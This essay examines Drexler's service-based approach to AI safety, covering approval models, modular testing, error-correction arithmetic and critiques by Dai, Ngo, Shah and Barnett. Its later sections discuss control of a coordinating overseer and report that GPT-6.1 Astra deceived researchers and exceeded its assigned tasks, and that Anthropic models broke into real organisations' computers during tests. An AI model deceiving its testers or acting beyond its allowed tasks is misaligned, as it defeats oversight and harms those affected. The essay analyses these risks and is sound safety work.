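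Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could still turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. They suggest that a second copy of Scientist AI could screen the questions and answers. Their paper is a research plan and doesn't test whether such a system would work. At the time, researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only in specialised areas with short theories, and nobody had shown that they would scale.

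The Scientist AI proposal exposes a gap in approval modelling. An approval model trained on people's reactions predicts what they would say, including when they are mistaken. Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote that this is safe" as a fact about the writer and estimate separately whether the thing is safe. But a harm predictor needs a definition of harm, and for anything less obvious than death or injury, its developers would have to rely on human judgement.

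### When people are the weak part

Wei Dai thought that human judgement might fail. Machine learning systems often go wrong in situations unlike their training data, and he argued that people may do the same. Advanced AI would make this worse by quickly changing people's circumstances, with new technologies and new kinds of persuasion. An approval model could then predict people's reactions perfectly and still recommend a disastrous action. Asking people in uncertain cases wouldn't help much, because the situation would be just as unfamiliar to them.

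Drexler acknowledges that systems that give people what they think they want can have bad results. Dai raised two such problems, which Drexler told him were "critically important", but Dai complained that the finished report gave such problems only three short paragraphs.

One advantage of a fixed approval model is that gradual persuasion can't change its predictions. If people came to approve of something only after months of clever persuasion, a model trained on older text might still predict disapproval. But it would be just as likely to predict disapproval when people had changed their minds for good reasons, so developers would need another way to distinguish the two cases.

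Shah was more hopeful. He suggested building services to judge how disruptive a new technology would be, how unsettled human values are on a question, and what blind spots people have. Dai asked how anyone would build them, since history offers few examples to learn from and a narrow system could easily miss what was new about a technology. A general reasoner might do better, but by the time one existed, AI would probably have already produced many of the dangerous technologies. Shah said he couldn't really explain how the services would work.

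Dai's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. He also asked how people would know whether to trust such a service's answers. They couldn't tell by checking whether people approved of the answers, because the service would exist to catch the cases where human approval is wrong.

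## Can ordinary engineering practice keep advanced AI safe?

Task limits and approval models will both have faults. Drexler expects developers to find and fix these faults much as software engineers already do, by building systems from separate parts, testing them before release and correcting problems that appear afterwards. Developers already have commercial reasons to work this way, because customers want products that behave predictably. He expects these practices to remain useful as AI becomes far more capable, though he doesn't think they guarantee safety.

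### Separate parts, separate tests

Drexler borrows two principles from software engineering. Modularity means dividing a system into parts with different jobs. Abstraction means engineers can use a part by knowing what it does, without knowing how it works inside. A self-driving car that takes spoken directions might have one part that recognises speech, another that interprets the request, and others that detect the road and plan a route. If the car drives to the wrong town, engineers can check the speech part's output before they look at the planner.

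An AI system with goals of its own might have reason to behave well only during tests. Drexler argues that a part tested separately, such as an approval model, has no such reason, so its test results are easier to interpret. Developers can also use other systems to attack the part, or compare it with rival versions.

Drexler also wants to keep development separate from use, so he favours releasing a fixed version of a trained system. Self-driving cars, for example, send their driving data to a central team, which trains a new version, tests it and releases it to every car.

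All this requires parts that engineers can identify. Drexler acknowledges that end-to-end training, which trains a whole system at once on its final results, tends to produce a black box whose inner divisions don't match any recognisable task. If this turned out to be the best way to build very broad systems, engineers might have no separate parts to test. He thought that unlikely in 2019, when researchers still struggled to transfer learning between similar video games. He found it hard to imagine what "single-system generalization" could mean across the full range of human knowledge.

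### Small failures before large ones

Drexler expects developers to get practice before the stakes become very high, because large failures rarely come before smaller ones. Physicists ran low-power nuclear chain reactions before anyone exploded a bomb, and small aircraft crashed before large ones. AI programs misread handwritten digits, and later mislabelled photographs, before vision failures occurred in self-driving cars. He argues that any kind of AI that could produce an enormous surprise will already have produced some impressive ones, which researchers will have studied eagerly.

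This is a good reason to expect warnings, but a warning helps only if people act on it in time, and small crashes didn't prevent large ones. The physicists also chose to start at low power, and a company racing its competitors might not be so patient. Some small failures are also poor practice for large ones. When a weak system tries to deceive its testers, they mostly learn to catch clumsy deception.

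Drexler also acknowledges that change could be faster than with any earlier technology if existing computers are already powerful enough for broadly superhuman AI and only the software is missing. He thinks developers could still avoid disaster through "informed caution and a security mindset". That may be true, but it would require more than ordinary engineering practice.

### One error, a million copies

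Drexler argues that if a company runs N copies of a system and pools their experience, they gather a given amount of it N times as fast as one copy would. If developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, any one copy's chance of encountering a given error is at most 1/N.

Suppose that a million self-driving cars all have software that brakes sharply behind a lorry carrying traffic lights. The first car to meet such a lorry reports the problem, and developers update every car before a second one meets it. At most one car ever makes the mistake. If each car was equally likely to be the unlucky one, then

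chance for each car ≤ 1 / 1,000,000

Centralised development has an advantage here, because human drivers can't learn nearly so well from strangers' mistakes. But the bound applies to each error separately. If the software contains 10,000 different errors, each car's chance of encountering at least one could be about 1%.

The bound also depends on a very fast correction. If developers take several days, more cars meet the error in the meantime:

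cars affected ≈ 1 + (number of cars × daily chance per car × days to fix)

With a million cars and a fix that takes a week, the result depends heavily on how common the situation is:

| How often each car meets the situation | Cars affected | Chance for each car |
|---|---|---|
| Once in a million days | About 8 | 0.0008% |
| Once in a thousand days | About 7,000 | 0.7% |

Drexler's condition that errors be corrected promptly addresses this problem, but it doesn't help when identical copies fail together. A particular date, or a malicious message sent to every copy, could trigger the same fault in all million copies at once. If just one error in a hundred works this way, a copy's average chance of encountering a given error is about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in a million.

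Prompt correction also comes too late if the first error is catastrophic. A fault that crashes one car leaves passengers in other cars unharmed, and they benefit from the fix, but a fault that brings down a power grid hurts everyone who uses the grid, whichever copy of the AI was responsible. Running more copies then brings the first disaster sooner. If each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance per day of causing a disaster, a single copy would take nearly three million years on average to cause one, while a million copies would take less than three years.

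### Powerful parts or weak ones

Testing is easiest when each part is simple. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, but that less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo used his own essay as an example of work that is hard to divide. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and keep revising that impression. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote about them. He accepted that an advanced AI might have parts, but he expected parts that people had specified, or could even understand, to be outperformed by parts that the system had learned. Learned parts wouldn't give engineers the same control. He pointed out that if they counted as services, we could also call each lobe of the human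 brain a "service".

Somebody or something also has to combine the services. Ngo imagined an overseer service that could do this for any task. It would need broad knowledge, superhuman planning and perhaps unlimited time to carry out long plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use perfectly obedient services to pursue them.

Shah replied that coordination can be divided into bounded services. One might break a request into steps, another choose a service for each step, and a third check the results. If long-term goals did emerge, developers could monitor which services the system called and limit the information each one received, though Shah accepted that the danger would remain. Ngo had anticipated the suggestion that an overseer could have bounded parts, and said the real disagreement would then be over whether such a system could compete.

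Shah's reply shows how a safer overseer might work, but it doesn't answer Ngo's question about competition. His approach also makes testing harder. A hundred services can form 4,950 different pairs and 161,700 different groups of three, and some combination could fail even if each service passes its own tests. Engineers usually keep this manageable by deciding in advance which parts may work together, but a system that has to handle any request must be able to combine services in ways nobody has tested.

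### Which services come first?

Wei Dai objected that even well-tested services might arrive in a dangerous order, extending his worry about services for judging new technologies. Many services that reduce risk seem to need general reasoning, while many that increase it need only narrow technical skill. Dai therefore expected the risky services to come first and opposed pushing for Drexler's model until people understood the problem better.

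Ngo called this a good point and withdrew his original conclusion, which had favoured work on making modular, bounded AI more competitive. Dai's pattern has exceptions. For example, finding security flaws is fairly narrow work that helps defenders, although it also helps attackers. But product testing can't fix the problem Dai raised. A service that passes its tests may still be dangerous if no one has yet built the service that would make it safe to use. Dai also suggested that research might eventually make AGI agents safe, even though they are very unsafe by default. He gave little reason to think this would be easier than making services safe.

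### One model behind many products

In 2023, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler had missed the importance of foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Barnett had gotten the impression from Drexler that developers would train a new model from scratch for each job, although he allowed that Drexler might not have meant this. Training that way would be extremely wasteful once a single run needed something like 10²⁵ calculations.

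Barnett illustrated the difference with invented costs. Automating each job from scratch would cost $1 trillion, while a general model would cost $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each job. Automating one job would cost $1 trillion either way, but automating ten would cost $10 trillion from scratch and $1.009 trillion with the general model. Automation could therefore spread very quickly once the general model existed, leaving less time to learn from small failures. Barnett noted that general models had improved in stages, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so it was still debatable how sudden the change would be.

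Barnett also saw that a problem in one foundation model could carry over to products throughout the economy. This further weakens the 1/N argument, because a translation service and a medical adviser from different companies might share a fault. He thought this might be roughly offset by the fact that so few companies can build such models, which makes development easier to control. That could help regulators, but it wouldn't stop the products from failing together.

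### Drexler's reassessments

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023 and thought its abstract model still fitted reality "quite well", even though language models were unlike anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but now a single kind of model could translate, write software and answer medical questions. He argued that this generality helped specialisation, because developers could adapt a general model to a narrow role through further training or written instructions.

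This is a fair defence of the services model, but giving an AI system a narrow role doesn't remove its other abilities. Drexler conceded that language models had "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complicated to build. He also thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed. He warned that a language model, which can imitate many kinds of character, could readily act out the worst kind of agent. In his review, he skipped the sections on learning from small failures and on safety guidelines, so he didn't update the parts of the engineering argument that most needed it.

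He returned to modularity in June 2025, in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, where he argued that economics would favour systems in which a general model directs many specialists. The cost of training depends roughly on the size of a model multiplied by the amount of training data. Larger models need proportionally more data, so the cost rises with the square of the size:

training cost ∝ size²

A model with 500 billion parameters is ten times as large as one with 50 billion, so it takes about 10² = 100 times as much computing to train. That computing could train about 100 of the smaller models. Drexler cites Biomni, a biomedical system in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

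Biomni shows that the arrangement works, though it has a general model at its centre. Drexler's evidence for an industry-wide shift is thinner, and includes an AI-written summary that he hadn't checked and told readers not to cite as fact. He also admits that scaling up general models had been easier, because finding experts and preparing data for each specialist model takes time and money.

Drexler thinks developers can isolate and monitor specialists more easily than one large model. But he now acknowledges that modularity can "create new risks through novel combinations", and that a coordinating model with few abilities of its own could direct enormous resources. This is close to Ngo's worry about the overseer. Drexler also expects the time needed to update a specialist to shrink from months to days. Faster updates would help developers correct errors but leave less time to test each correction.

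Drexler's more recent essays put less weight on making each part reliable. In January 2025, in his series *AI Prospects*, he argued that people don't have to trust AI systems smarter than themselves. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his later summary of the series, explains that trust can come from the way people organise a project. Competing systems propose plans, other systems criticise the plans, people choose among them, and further systems carry out limited tasks under supervision. Drexler still counts reward hacking and deception among the "real risks", but he regards them as engineering and governance problems, not inevitable results of greater ability.

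Human institutions do get good work out of unreliable people in this way, but the benefit depends on the checkers making different mistakes. If two checkers each miss one fault in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one fault in 10,000. If they descend from the same foundation model and have identical blind spots, one fault in a hundred still gets through. Drexler recommends diverse models for this reason, but Barnett's point about common ancestry suggests that real diversity may be hard to get.

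### A release that failed its tests

Testing before release had a clear success in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short on safety. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that gave the same reason.

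GPT-6.1 Astra failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and it was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

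The case supports Drexler's claim that developers don't simply ignore strange failures. It also goes a little beyond his argument, because he expected testing to work best on products with well-defined jobs, and here it caught serious faults in a broad model meant to work by itself. OpenAI then gave up a release that it had strong commercial reasons to want.

But the model's attempts at deception show why Drexler wanted to test simpler parts separately. Researchers can count only the deception they notice, so a model that deceived them more skilfully might have passed. We also can't tell from the cancelled release how many faults the same tests missed in models that OpenAI did release. Gangwar notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation. At that pace, developers have little time to learn from how one model is used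 before they finish the next.

Tests can also cause the harm they are supposed to prevent, as when Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' computers during tests of hacking skills. Isolating a dangerous test is ordinary engineering practice, but in this case people did it incorrectly. Drexler would approve of Anthropic's decision to cut off web access in its internal tests, but Anthropic made it only after these break-ins.
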